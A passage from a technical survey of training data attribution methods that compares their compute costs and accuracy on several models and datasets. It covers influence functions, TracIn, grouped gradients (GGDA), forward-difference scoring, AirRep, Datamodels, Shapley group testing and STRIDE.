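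Software can also save storage without approximation. For each token, a layer's gradient is the product of an input list and an output list, so software can store the two lists instead of multiplying them out. For a text of 128 tokens, the lists take about 655,000 numbers in the same layer, compared with 4.2 million for the full gradient. Beyond 819 tokens, the lists take more space than the full gradient. Grosse and colleagues used a related approach to hold many queries in memory at once. After applying the inverse curvature to each layer's query gradient, they approximated the result by a sum of 32 such products, with negligible error in the final scores.

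### Computing time and accuracy up to seven billion parameters

Liu and colleagues compared these options in September 2026 on three language models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion and OLMo-3 with seven billion. They trained each model for 16 more steps on 512 short texts, then repeated this 50 times, leaving out a different text each time. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the order of the resulting changes in loss on 64 new texts.

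The AdamW formula in the table comes from Deng and colleagues and follows an example's effect to the end of training. The masked versions averaged scores from ten masks, each with 512 or 8,192 entries per layer. The projected EK-FAC used 64 mixtures on each side of a layer. Each cell gives the rank correlation and the time to score all 64 queries on one B200 chip. A dash means the method ran out of memory or disk space.

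| Method | GPT-2, 124 million | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW formula, 512 entries | 0.680 (10 s) | 0.526 (51 s) | 0.437 (73 s) |
| AdamW formula, 8,192 entries | 0.762 (28 s) | 0.639 (103 s) | 0.633 (170 s) |
| AdamW formula, full gradients | 0.845 (1,137 s) | – | – |
| EK-FAC, projected | 0.699 (15 s) | 0.420 (50 s) | 0.303 (126 s) |
| EK-FAC, full gradients | 0.664 (17 s) | 0.434 (447 s) | 0.402 (3,444 s) |
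| SOURCE | 0.773 (846 s) | 0.275 (28,026 s) | – |

Projection made little difference to EK-FAC on the smaller models, apart from making it nine times faster on Qwen. On OLMo, projection made EK-FAC 27 times faster but reduced the correlation by a quarter. Larger masks consistently improved the AdamW scores, even though ten masks of 8,192 entries cover only about 0.6% of the weights in one of Qwen's large MLP matrices.

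The masked AdamW method with 8,192 entries had a higher correlation than full EK-FAC on all three models. This suggests that modelling training accurately can matter more than keeping every gradient entry. But the test favours the AdamW method, because it measures the effect of leaving a text out of a particular short run, which is exactly what the AdamW formula estimates, whereas EK-FAC uses only the final weights. The models also come from different families, so the lower correlations on the larger models may not be due to size alone.

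Liu and colleagues tested their own library and used one training run per model, so small differences in score mean little. For example, two implementations of full EK-FAC scored 0.664 and 0.681 on GPT-2. The benchmark tested only total scores, not whether they were divided accurately among layers.

The library can handle much larger models. With four H200 chips and projected gradients, it processed 5.6 texts per second, each 512 tokens long, through EK-FAC for a model with 110 billion parameters. At that rate, a billion tokens would take about four days and a trillion about 11 years. The researchers did not measure accuracy at this size.

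### Selecting different examples for each layer

Layer scores can also guide training directly. Liu and colleagues tried a method that Pingbang Hu and coauthors had published earlier in 2026. Liu's team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions to improve its summaries of conversations. At each step, the program compared the gradients of eight training examples with that of one example summary and removed the four lowest-scoring examples from the update.

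In one version, the program added the scores from all layers and removed the same four examples from every layer. In the other, it ranked the examples separately for each layer, so it could keep an example's helpful update in one layer and drop its harmful update in another.

Liu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the correct text better, and averaged each result over three runs. Training on every example gave 6.31, separate selection for each layer gave 5.11, and shared selection was between the two. With LoRA, separate selection gave 4.87, again compared with 6.31 for training on every example. Scoring and selection raised the time per step from 89 to 146 milliseconds when training all the weights.

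Comparing the two forms of selection is more informative than comparing either with ordinary training, because both removed half of each batch. Training on every example made the model worse at summaries over time, and none of the three versions removed examples at random, so some of the improvement over ordinary training may have come simply from learning less from unrelated instructions.

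## From 2024: one gradient for each group of examples

Restricting layers and projecting gradients make each gradient shorter but still leave one for every training example. In October 2024, Ley and colleagues proposed computing fewer gradients. Their framework, Generalized Group Data Attribution (GGDA), divides the n training examples into k non-overlapping groups and gives each group a single score.

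The gradient of a sum of losses is the sum of their gradients, so the method can add up the losses of a group's members and run backpropagation once to get the group's gradient. Suppose two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2), and the query's gradient is (2, −1). Scored separately by their dot products with the query's gradient, the examples get 5 and −4. The group's gradient is (2, 3), which gets a score of 1, the sum of the two separate scores.

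Grouping therefore adds no error to the total for TracIn, or for influence functions that use the same curvature matrix for groups as for single examples, but the total still leaves out interactions between examples.

GGDA also allows any function of the weights as the query, such as accuracy on a whole test set or a measure of fairness, even if it can't be split into contributions from individual test examples. But the gradient-based versions need a query that changes smoothly with the weights. Accuracy doesn't, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves every prediction the same, so a researcher would have to use something like the average test loss instead.

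### Effects too small to measure

Ley and colleagues have doubts about single-example effects because developers often want training to be stable and differentially private. A stable training procedure produces nearly the same model when one example changes, which helps the model perform well on new data. A differentially private procedure makes it hard to tell from the model whether any one person's data was in the training set. The more stable or private the procedure is, the smaller the leave-one-out effect must be.

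Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with a small image network in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*. They tried to average out random differences between training runs, but single examples would have needed far too many runs, so they measured the effects of groups instead.

Grouping makes effects much easier to measure if the members affect the query in the same direction. If 64 examples each have the same small effect and the effects add up, the group's effect is 64 times as large, while the random variation between runs stays about the same. Because precision improves with the square root of the number of runs, measuring the group's effect to the same relative precision takes 64², or 4,096, times fewer runs. If half of the members help and half harm, though, the group's effect may be as hard to detect as a single example's.

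A group of 64 is also negligible among billions of examples, so by this argument groups would have to grow with the dataset. The argument also applies only to effects measured by retraining. A TracIn or influence score is computed from gradients at fixed weights, so it is well defined even when the effect it predicts is too small to check. The argument is therefore a better reason to test attribution on groups than to compute scores only for groups.

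### What a batched gradient saves

The saving is clearest for retraining. Measuring every leave-one-out effect for n examples takes n + 1 training runs, including one on the full dataset, and measuring every leave-group-out effect for k groups takes k + 1. Dividing the 60,000 MNIST digits into groups of 64 reduces the number of runs from 60,001 to 939, before any repeats to reduce noise.

Gradient methods save less from grouping, because every example still goes through the network forwards and backwards, so the total arithmetic in these passes is the same. Grouping changes the number of gradients produced and how well the hardware is used.

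Ley and colleagues' MNIST network has about 165,000 weights, so storing a gradient for every image takes about 39 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing one gradient for each group of 64 images takes 0.6 gigabytes, and each new query needs 64 times fewer dot products.

Grouping is faster because a GPU can process many examples at once, so a small batch takes hardly longer than a single example. The table gives some of the runtimes that Ley and colleagues reported. The time per group is the MNIST runtime divided by the number of groups.

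| Examples per group | TracIn, MNIST | Time per MNIST group | TracIn, CIFAR-10 | LiSSA, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 208 s | 3.5 ms | 558 s | 835 s |
| 4 | 55.9 s | 3.7 ms | 172 s | 544 s |
| 16 | 18.1 s | 4.8 ms | 59.0 s | 468 s |
| 64 | 8.18 s | 8.7 ms | 31.6 s | 452 s |
| 256 | 5.69 s | 24 ms | 24.1 s | 447 s |

A group of four takes almost the same time as one example, so the runtime falls nearly fourfold. Larger groups keep the hardware busier, so further increases in group size save less time. They save none once a group exceeds the largest batch that fits in memory, because the program must then split the group and add up the pieces. If that batch holds b examples, grouping can reduce the number of batches from n to n/b at best.

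Groups of one and four took nearly the same time, which suggests that the single-example baseline processed one example at a time. If so, much of the reported speedup, which reaches 10 to 50 times, comes from batching, and other software can batch examples and still score each one separately.

LiSSA gains much less from grouping because it spends most of its time approximating the inverse curvature. With the settings in the paper's appendix, this approximation takes 20 repeats of 200 steps, regardless of the number of groups. Grouping reduces only the remaining work, so the runtime never falls far below 450 seconds.

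### A curvature matrix built from groups

Grouping does change the answer for methods that estimate the curvature from the training gradients. The usual estimate, the empirical Fisher matrix, multiplies each example's gradient by itself and adds up the results. Ley and colleagues' version uses group gradients instead, which avoids computing the individual ones.

If a model has one weight and a group contains two examples with gradients +1 and −1, the ordinary matrix is (+1)² + (−1)² = 2. The group's gradient is 0, so the grouped matrix is 0. If both gradients are +1, the ordinary matrix is still 2, but the grouped matrix is (1 + 1)² = 4. This overestimate does little harm if all groups are the same size and contain very similar gradients, because it multiplies the whole matrix by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. In groups whose gradients differ in sign, the grouped matrix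 can make a direction look flat when it isn't.

The scores that use this matrix got worse in large groups. On QNLI, a dataset of question and sentence pairs, the Fisher method's score for finding wrong labels was 0.667 with single examples, 0.695 with groups of four and 0.508 with groups of 256. Checking in random order would score 0.5. The distorted curvature may be part of the reason, but mixing right and wrong labels in a group would also lower the score.

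### Random groups and gradient clusters

Ley and colleagues tested the framework on MNIST, CIFAR-10, 50,000 pairs from QNLI, and HELOC, a set of 9,871 credit applications. The models were logistic regression, small fully connected networks, ResNet-18 and BERT. Groups held up to 1,024 examples.

They compared four ways of forming groups. One grouped examples at random. The other three used k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats. They ran k-means on the raw inputs, on the model's internal representations, and on a short gradient for each example, taken with respect to the activations just before the classification layer. On the MNIST network, this gradient has 150 entries.

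The top-scoring random groups of 64 examples had about as many negative scores as positive ones. If all scores were the same size and half were negative, the best of 938 random groups would have about 45 positive members by chance. The even split therefore suggests that a few large scores determined the totals. With gradient clustering, all 64 members of the top group had positive scores under each of the three attribution methods compared, though this result describes only the top group.

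The researchers removed the highest-ranked 20% of the training data and retrained. Of the four kinds of group, those based on gradient clusters led to the largest drop in accuracy. With clusters of up to 64 examples, the drop was about the same as with single-example scores.

Clustering needs a forward pass and a short backward step for every example before scoring can begin. It also needs a k-means calculation, and Ley and colleagues do not state whether their runtimes include it. On the MNIST network with groups of 64, one round of k-means compares 60,000 examples with 938 centres in 150 dimensions, which takes about 8.4 billion multiplications. Computing all the gradients takes about 22 billion, so three rounds would take more arithmetic than the gradients, and the researchers allowed up to 60 rounds. Clustering is a smaller share of the computation for ResNet-18 or BERT, where gradients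 take far more. A researcher can also reuse the groups for later queries.

### Finding wrong labels

For the label test, the researchers gave some training examples wrong labels, trained a model and checked the members of the lowest-scoring groups first. The results below are areas under the curve that plots wrong labels found against examples checked. Again, 0.5 corresponds to a random order.

| Method and dataset | 1 per group | 16 per group | 64 per group | 256 per group |
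|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, MNIST | 0.637 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| LiSSA, MNIST | 0.640 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.534 |
| TracIn, CIFAR-10 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| LiSSA, CIFAR-10 | 0.656 | 0.661 | 0.678 | 0.685 |
| TracIn, QNLI | 0.543 | 0.537 | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Groups of up to 64 examples did as well as single examples on both image datasets. With groups of 256, both methods lost most of their advantage over random checking on MNIST but none of it on CIFAR-10. The right group size therefore depends on the dataset, and a researcher can't find it from the runtime alone. On QNLI, TracIn was barely better than random with any group size, so its similar scores across group sizes are little evidence about the effect of grouping.

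The single-example scores were also weak baselines. Ley and colleagues computed TracIn from only the final checkpoint, which Pruthi and colleagues had found less accurate than one from the middle of training. TRAK scored within about 0.02 of random on all three of these datasets, with or without groups.

### Pruning without a random baseline

Grouping appears to work best for pruning, where a developer removes the least useful data and trains on the rest. The table gives test accuracy after pruning by TracIn scores, computed for single examples and for groups of 1,024.

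| Dataset | Removed | Single examples | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% | 95.8% | 97.5% |
| | 75% | 85.8% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 89.9% | 92.1% |
| | 75% | 74.4% | 87.5% |
| QNLI | 25% | 74.9% | 85.9% |
| | 75% | 46.4% | 83.3% |

The groups are clearly better than single examples here, but that doesn't show that their scores are informative, because neither the main results nor the appendix includes a model trained after removing the same amount of data at random. A random quarter of MNIST is still 15,000 images, which may be enough to reach similar accuracy.

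Pruning by single scores may have been worse than random removal. QNLI has two classes, so 46.4% is no better than guessing. On HELOC, which also has two classes, logistic regression and both neural networks all scored 47.9% after TracIn had removed 75% of the data. This would happen if all three models predicted the same class for every example, so the pruning had probably removed nearly all of the other class. Removing whole clusters is less precise and may have kept a better balance of classes by accident.

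The test that removed the highest-ranked data also lacks a random baseline. The random groups are close to one, and removing gradient clusters did more damage than removing those groups. But removing any whole cluster, whatever its score, takes away similar examples that the remaining ones may not replace. Removing the same clusters in random order would separate the value of the scores from the effect of clustering.

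Scores for individual examples can be useful for pruning if a developer removes less data. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about ten billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and scored each text by its total contribution over the training run. About 16% of the texts had negative scores. When they removed these and retrained, the model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps than with the full data. Pruning by influence functions helped slightly less.

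### One direction for each query

For a single query, there is a way to score every example separately with less arithmetic than GGDA needs. It starts from the fact that all the examples' scores are dot products with the same vector:

score of example i = v · G(i)

For TracIn at one checkpoint, v is the query's gradient Q. For the influence function, it is H⁻¹Q. Neither depends on the training example.

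A dot product between v and a gradient is the rate at which the loss changes when the weights move along v. The program can therefore measure it without computing the gradient. It moves the weights a small distance h in each direction along v, runs every training example forwards both times, and compares the losses:

v · G(i) ≈ [loss of i at (w + hv) − loss of i at (w − hv)] / 2h

Suppose a linear model has two weights, both 0, and the loss is half the squared error. An example with inputs (3, 1) and target −1 has the gradient (3, 1). If v is (2, −1), the example's score is 5. With h = 0.01, the losses at weights hv and −hv are 0.55125 and 0.45125. Their difference divided by 0.02 is also 5.

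A forward pass on a batch produces a separate loss for each example, so this method can use the largest batches and still give n individual scores. It needs two forward passes over the data. Computing a gradient takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, whether the software computes it for one example or as part of a group. TracIn needs a new v at each checkpoint, so it needs two forward passes per checkpoint. The influence function still needs the inverse curvature for each query.

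The step size h must be small enough that the losses change at a nearly constant rate, but not so small that rounding errors can be larger than the difference being measured. Forward-mode differentiation needs no step size because it computes the rate of change alongside the loss, with roughly as much arithmetic as two forward passes.

Pruning and label checking each need only one ranking of the training set. If examples are ranked by their effect on the average test loss, the whole test set provides a single direction, so grouping saves no arithmetic.

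### Forward passes in practice

Ko and colleagues built a method on the same symmetry. They compared how a test loss changes when a training example is removed with how the loss on that training example changes when the test example is added to training. Influence functions and TracIn estimate the same value for both changes, up to sign, because swapping the two gradients leaves the product unchanged.

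They also checked the relationship by retraining. For single examples in logistic regression, the two effects had Spearman rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.90 on three image datasets. For groups of examples in a convolutional network, the correlations were 0.88 to 0.99. The researchers had given each group a share of wrong labels, ranging from 0% to 100%, which made the groups unusually easy to rank.

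Their method, Forward-INF, takes several gradient steps that raise the loss on the query, then measures how much the loss on each training example has changed. With one very small step, this is the calculation above. Larger or repeated steps go beyond the straight-line approximation.

One test used a training image as the query and checked whether each method ranked that same image first in the training set. On CIFAR-10, Forward-INF always ranked it first and took 0.3 minutes per query. TracIn with one checkpoint ranked it first 2% of the time and took 12 minutes per query. Ko and colleagues explain that other images can have larger gradients that point in a similar direction, so they get higher TracIn scores than the query image itself.

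The difference in speed supports the use of forward passes, but forward passes can't explain the difference in accuracy, because with one tiny step Forward-INF would rank the examples exactly as TracIn does at the same weights. The longer steps probably matter more for accuracy. The test also suits the method, because raising the loss on an image directly raises the loss on its copy. The researchers suggest choosing the number and size of steps on similar tests with known copies.

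The quality of the direction matters as much as how the software measures change along it. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) describes a method that makes an image generator forget an image it generated, then looks for the training images whose losses change. A simpler version that used one or ten plain SGD steps did no better than chance. A poor direction would spoil group scores too, because they use the same v.

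That study also includes the kind of comparison missing from Ley and colleagues' pruning test. The researchers removed the images that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and calculated how many random images they would have to remove to increase the loss by the same amount.

### Separate scores from one batch

Backpropagation can also score each example in a batch separately without building a gradient for each one. Wang and colleagues call their version of this the ghost dot-product. It uses the inputs and output gradients of each linear layer, which dattri-LLM also stores.

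For a single input vector, the layer's gradient is the product of these two lists, so the dot product of two gradients splits into two short ones:

(example's inputs · query's inputs) × (example's output gradients · query's output gradients)

If the inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 1) and the output gradients are 2 and −1, this gives 5 × −2 = −10. The full gradients are (2, 4) and (−3, −1), and their dot product is also −10. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the short version takes about 5,000 multiplications instead of 4.2 million. For text, the program must add up these products over pairs of tokens, so the saving is smaller.

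Wang and colleagues added the query to each training batch and computed all the scores during training's usual backward pass. On GPT-2, this took almost the same time as ordinary training and was more than 30 times faster than a direct implementation. It also avoids storing a separate gradient for each example, which, as *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* points out, takes memory proportional to the batch size times the number of weights. For GPT-2's 124 million weights and a batch of 64, that is about 32 gigabytes.

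The 30-fold gain is similar in size to those from grouping, but each example keeps its own score. The two comparisons used different models and hardware, so they don't show which method is faster. But because a similar gain is possible without grouping, a slow baseline makes it hard to tell how much grouping itself contributes.

### When grouping saves most

Grouping becomes more useful as the number of queries grows. Shifting the weights takes two new passes over the data for each query, but stored gradients can serve any number of queries. The table estimates the arithmetic for a fully connected network, in units of one forward pass over all the training data. The figures leave out clustering and curvature.

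| Method | 1 query | 10 queries | 1,000 queries | Stored gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shifted passes per query | 2 | 20 | 2,000 | None |
| One gradient per example | 4 | 13 | 1,003 | n |
| One gradient per group of 64 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 19 | n/64 |

In this kind of network, a dot product with one stored gradient takes about as much arithmetic as running one example forward. Grouping divides the arithmetic for these dot products by 64, which saves a lot of computation when there are many queries.

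In a language model, the dot products make up a smaller share of the computation, because the forward pass uses each weight once for every token and the dot product uses it only once for the whole text. With texts of 500 tokens, 1,000 queries would take about 5 units with individual gradients and 3 with groups. The larger benefit of grouping is then the reduction in storage, which is a factor of 64 for either kind of model. Projecting the gradients also saves storage and keeps the examples separate, so a developer with limited space has to choose between less precise scores for individual examples and more precise totals for groups.

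Retraining still benefits most, because no calculation along a single direction can replace it.

### AirRep: learning to score groups

Another option is to train a model to predict the effects of groups. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with AirRep, an encoder that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers. The score for a single example is the dot product of its list with the query's.

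For a group, AirRep takes a weighted average of these scores. The weight of example i is proportional to exp(|sᵢ|), where sᵢ is its score. Suppose three examples have scores of 3, −1 and 0. Their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the group's score is 2.4, compared with a plain average of 0.67. Because the weights depend on the absolute value of the score, a strongly harmful example also gets a large weight. Examples with scores near zero get small weights, which fits Sun and colleagues' observation that most training examples only add noise to the prediction for a given query.

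Adding one example to a group changes the weights of all the others, so the score isn't a sum of fixed individual contributions. Ten copies of an example get the same score as one copy, which is odd for a measure of group influence but matters little for comparing groups of equal size, as the encoder was trained to do. Because the weights also change with the query, software can't combine a group's members into one list in advance. AirRep keeps a list for every example, so a researcher can form new groups at any time.

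To produce training data for the encoder, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters separately on each of 10,000 sets of 1,000 examples. They measured each resulting model's loss on other texts, then trained the encoder to predict which of two sets would give the lower loss on a given text. They excluded pairs with nearly equal losses, because training noise could easily reverse their order.

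The main test used four datasets that the encoder had not seen in training. The table compares AirRep with the encoder before this training and with the largest version of LoGRA, which stores 18,432 numbers per example. The scores are linear datamodeling scores multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Encoder before training | LoGRA | AirRep |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN (language tasks) | 0.92 | 19.75 | 21.11 |
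| Alpaca (instructions) | 1.74 | 12.38 | 22.58 |
| Tulu (mixed instructions) | 1.14 | 14.88 | 15.14 |
| SafeRLHF (safe and unsafe answers) | 26.80 | 26.82 | 46.08 |
| Average | 7.65 | 18.45 | 26.23 |

Training on measured group effects made a large difference on every dataset. But AirRep's advantage over LoGRA was small on FLAN and Tulu, and more than half of the average gain came from SafeRLHF, where even the untrained encoder matched LoGRA. The test also resembles AirRep's training, since both involve ranking sets of examples by the results of fine-tuning. That is a fair test of a method built for this purpose, but LoGRA isn't trained on such results.

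Once trained, AirRep processes examples about 80 times faster than the gradient methods and needs 48 times less storage than the largest LoGRA, but it takes much more initial work. Fine-tuning on 10,000 sets for two epochs takes 20 million training passes on single examples, and measuring each model's loss on 10,000 texts takes another 100 million forward passes. At three forward passes per gradient, the total is about as much arithmetic as computing gradients for 50 million texts of similar length. AirRep therefore makes sense for very large datasets, or when one encoder can serve many models. Sun and colleagues report that an encoder also works for models it was not trained on.

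## Finding the examples behind a group's score, 2019 to 2026

A developer who finds that a website's documents harm a model may want to remove only the few responsible. The group's total score doesn't identify them, so the developer needs more measurements. They can repeatedly split the group and measure each part, or measure many overlapping groups and solve for the members' scores. If scoring every member individually would take too much compute, they can use a faster filter to choose which ones to score.

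### Repeated halving

Suppose one of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) training examples makes a model repeat a false claim. A researcher retrains the model without half of the examples. If the claim disappears, the cause is in the half she removed; otherwise it is in the other half. She then puts all the examples back, removes half of the remaining candidates and retrains again. After 20 runs, one candidate is left, whereas removing examples one at a time could take more than a million runs.

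Random differences between runs make this less reliable. If each run has a 5% chance of pointing to the wrong half, all 20 are right only 36% of the time. The early runs are also hard to interpret, because removing half of the data changes the model in many other ways.

Halving is a form of group testing, a search method that Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) describe in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*. In the classic version, each item is either good or defective, and a pool tests positive if it contains at least one defective item, no matter how many good items are in it. But a group of training examples can score near zero even when it contains an influential one, because the examples' effects can be positive or negative and can interact.

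If a half contains one example with a score of +10 and one with −10, its total is zero, and the researcher wrongly clears it. Scores of +10 and −9 can also mislead, because they add up to +1, and a single +2 in the other half would draw the search away from the two most influential examples. Shuffling the examples and splitting them again helps, because each random split separates a given pair about half of the time. After five splits, the chance that the pair was always together is about 3%. But if a half contains thousands of examples with opposing scores, it will still contain thousands after every shuffle.

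Duplicates cause a different failure. If two copies of the responsible example fall into different halves, removing either half leaves one copy, and the model still makes the claim. Every later run also includes a copy, so the search ends at an arbitrary one of the remaining suspects. The same problem arises if the copies start in the same half and a later split separates them, so the search is sure to end at a copy only if the two stay together until they are the last two suspects. Training on each half alone would show that both halves can produce the claim, but later rounds would then train on smaller and smaller datasets, producing models with little in common with the original.

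The spread of the members' scores can reveal cancellation. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measures this spread as half the variance, which is 50 for scores of +10 and −10 but zero for two scores of zero, although both pairs have the same total. The paper also clusters the members by their estimated effects on the weights and splits the group's total into a score for each cluster. In tests on small image classifiers, the standard group estimate tended to be less accurate when the spread was larger. These calculations need a gradient for every member, so they can explain a suspicious total but don't avoid the work of scoring individuals.

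Grouping examples with similar scores before splitting would reduce cancellation. *Group-Level Data Selection for Efficient Pretraining* (2025) found that clusters based on influence represented their members' scores better than clusters based on meaning. But examples in the same cluster offset more of one another's effects when used together, so this grouping may worsen the problem with duplicates.

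### Solving for scores from overlapping groups

With overlapping groups, a researcher can plan all the measurements in advance. Suppose seven examples are each placed in a different combination of three groups. If only one example matters and the groups' measured effects are 4, 0 and 4, it must be the example in the first and third groups but not the second. In the same way, 20 groups are enough to identify one example among about a million.

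The same measurements could come from two examples that each score 4, one only in the first group and one only in the third. Sparse regression chooses between such explanations by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on the sum of the scores' absolute values. That sum is 4 for the single example and 8 for the pair, so the method chooses the single example, which is wrong if there were two.

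### Datamodels

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) used this approach on image classifiers. They trained 300,000 models from scratch, each on a random half of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For every test image, they recorded how far each model's output for the correct class exceeded its highest output for a wrong class. They then used sparse regression to give each training image a score, so that adding the scores of the images in a subset would predict the result of training on it. The same models served all 10,000 test images.

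Each model took 17 seconds to train on one A100 chip. A machine with eight of these chips could train 40,000 models a day, so the whole set would take about a week. Training this many models is practical for small classifiers but not for large language models. *DsDm* (2024) describes regression as the optimal way to estimate additive scores, but notes that collecting the results of so many training runs takes a lot of compute.

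Training on random halves took more runs than removing one image at a time, which would have needed only 50,001, but it measured each image's effect more precisely. Each image was missing from about 150,000 models, enough to detect an effect that would be lost in the noise between two runs. Scores fitted to 10,000 models with the best penalty predicted the results of new subsets more accurately than scores fitted to all 300,000 without a penalty.

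On new random halves, the predictions correlated above 0.99 with the measured outputs, averaged over 100 models per subset. Some of this correlation comes from combining easy and difficult test images, although the relationship also held for the individual images that Ilyas and colleagues plotted. In a harder test, they removed between 10 and 1,280 chosen training images and retrained. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. Both figures combine groups of very different sizes, which probably makes the effects easier to rank.

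The best evidence that the method finds the right members comes from removing the highest-scoring images until the model misclassifies a test image. The researchers estimated that removing fewer than 40 training images would be enough for a fifth of the test images. The lowest estimate from the other methods, which included influence functions and TracIn, was more than 600. The researchers checked their own estimates by retraining without the chosen images, and the model misclassified the test image in over 90% of 300 cases.

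### Why subset size matters for duplicates

The scores also depend on how large the random subsets are. Suppose five identical images raise the output for a test image by 1 if at least one of them is in the training set. Without the sparsity penalty, regression gives each copy a score equal to the average difference in output between models trained with it and without it.

| Share of the data in each subset | Chance that all five copies are missing | Score of each copy | Sum of the five scores |
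|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 0.66 | 3.28 |
| 20% | 33% | 0.41 | 2.05 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.02 |

Removing all five copies from the full dataset has an effect of 1. With large subsets, each copy appears to have little effect, and the penalty would probably reduce its score to zero. With small subsets, the copies get nonzero scores, but those scores add up to more than 1.

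Ilyas and colleagues trained between 300,000 and 1.5 million CIFAR-10 models for each of these four subset sizes. In one case, scores from 10% subsets identified near-duplicates of a test image that scores from 50% subsets missed. They suggest using small subsets to find effects shared by many examples, and large subsets when a prediction depends on only a few examples.

### Group testing for Shapley values

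Jia and colleagues used random groups to estimate Shapley values, which average what an example adds to every possible subset of the others. The standard method puts the examples in a random order, adds them one at a time and records the change in performance after each addition. For N examples, reaching a given accuracy this way requires training a number of models proportional to N² log N.

The group-testing method trains each model on a random group of random size. It estimates the difference between two examples' values by taking a weighted average of the results from groups that contain exactly one of them. It then looks for a set of values that fits all the estimated differences and adds up to the performance of a model trained on the full dataset.

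Each run provides information about many pairs, so the number of models grows only as N(log N)². For 1,000 examples, that is about 48,000 models instead of about 7 million, ignoring constants that depend on the required accuracy.

The gain has been hard to reproduce in practice. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, pointed out that when two examples are compared, groups containing both or neither add nothing. By their formula, only 13% of the groups are useful for a given pair when there are 1,000 examples. They improved the method, but their own test of the improved version and several other studies they cite found no clear advantage over random orderings. Random orderings measure an example's contribution directly, so their estimates are less noisy when N is small.

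### What sparsity assumes

Sparse regression works if only a few examples matter for each query and their effects roughly add up. The number of groups it needs then grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where k is the number of examples that matter and n is the size of the dataset. With 11.4 million examples, k log(n/k) is about 620 when k is 50 and about 39,000 when k is 5,000.

Influence may be spread across too many examples for sparse regression to recover. The German institute appliedAI notes in its summary of Grosse and colleagues' study that a few texts had far more influence than the median text, but even their influence was small in absolute terms. The summary suggests that the models' outputs blend many texts. If ten examples have scores of 1 and 100,000 have scores of 0.001, sparse regression may find the first ten and set the rest to zero, even though the rest contribute ten times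 as much in total.

Jia and colleagues also proposed a sparse method for Shapley values, after observing that most values in a sample of 1,000 MNIST digits were close to the average. The method solves for differences from the average instead of assuming most values are zero. It also assumes that adding data never makes the model worse, which is often untrue of mislabelled examples.

### STRIDE: simulating the training runs

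*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse regression to language models without retraining them for each group. For each random subset of the training texts, the method learns a small correction to a fixed model's outputs, calculated from the model's internal activations. The correction must improve predictions on the subset while changing other predictions as little as possible. For a new query, the method applies each correction, measures the change in loss and solves for the scores of individual texts. The largest experiment used 1,000 subsets of about 11.4 million examples.

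On four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE's linear datamodeling scores ranged from 0.158 to 0.179. AirRep scored 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models. STRIDE took 9.9 hours on the largest model, and the researchers estimated that AirRep would take 116 hours. These scores are correlations, and they are still low. The test also favours STRIDE, because STRIDE's training explicitly encourages the subsets' effects to add up.

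The researchers also tested whether the scores could find particular examples. They added copies of mathematics problems to a collection of web text, fine-tuned a half-billion-parameter model on the result, and looked for each problem's copy among the highest and lowest scores. LoGRA found 62.1% of the copies, and 74.2% were found by either LoGRA or STRIDE. A random selection would find about 1.1%, so the longer list of candidates explains little of the gain. About a quarter of the copies were still missed, even though exact copies should be among the easiest examples to find.

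AirRep found more copies, but mostly by matching text, whether or not the text had affected the model. Its recall was lower for problems the model had memorised (89.8%) than for those it hadn't (94.2%).

Some recent work scores only groups. *Tracing Generated Samples to Training-Data Clusters in Flow-Matching Models* (2026) traces generated faces to 12 clusters of training images and leaves scores for individual images to later research. The researchers chose 12 because using more produced clusters that were too similar to one another.

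### When halving saves work

The table compares the number of retraining runs for 2²⁰ examples, not counting the original model. The last two figures omit constants, which can be large.

| Method | Runs | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one example at a time | 1,048,576 | Each effect is larger than the noise |
| Repeated halving | 20 | One example is responsible |
| Sparse regression | About 500 | About 50 examples matter and their effects add up |
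| Group testing for Shapley values | About 200 million | The performance measure has a limited range |

Halving can therefore save a lot of retraining if its assumption holds. It usually saves no computation when groups are scored with gradients, because the first round already runs every example through the network to score the two halves. Later rounds repeat this work for smaller groups, roughly doubling the total. The directional-derivative method from the previous section scores every example individually in one round, so no search is needed.

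With many queries, however, software could save computation by storing the summed gradient of every half, quarter and smaller group, down to single examples. This would take twice as much storage as the individual gradients alone, but each new query would need only 40 dot products, rather than a million, to reach one example. Gradients that cancel out within a group's sum could still send the search to the wrong example.

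### Filtering before scoring

Computing the gradient of every training text takes about as much arithmetic as training did, if the model saw each text once. Researchers therefore often choose candidates with a filter that takes little compute, then calculate influence scores only for those. Grosse and colleagues tried this with TF-IDF, which ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. They kept the top 10,000 texts for each query.

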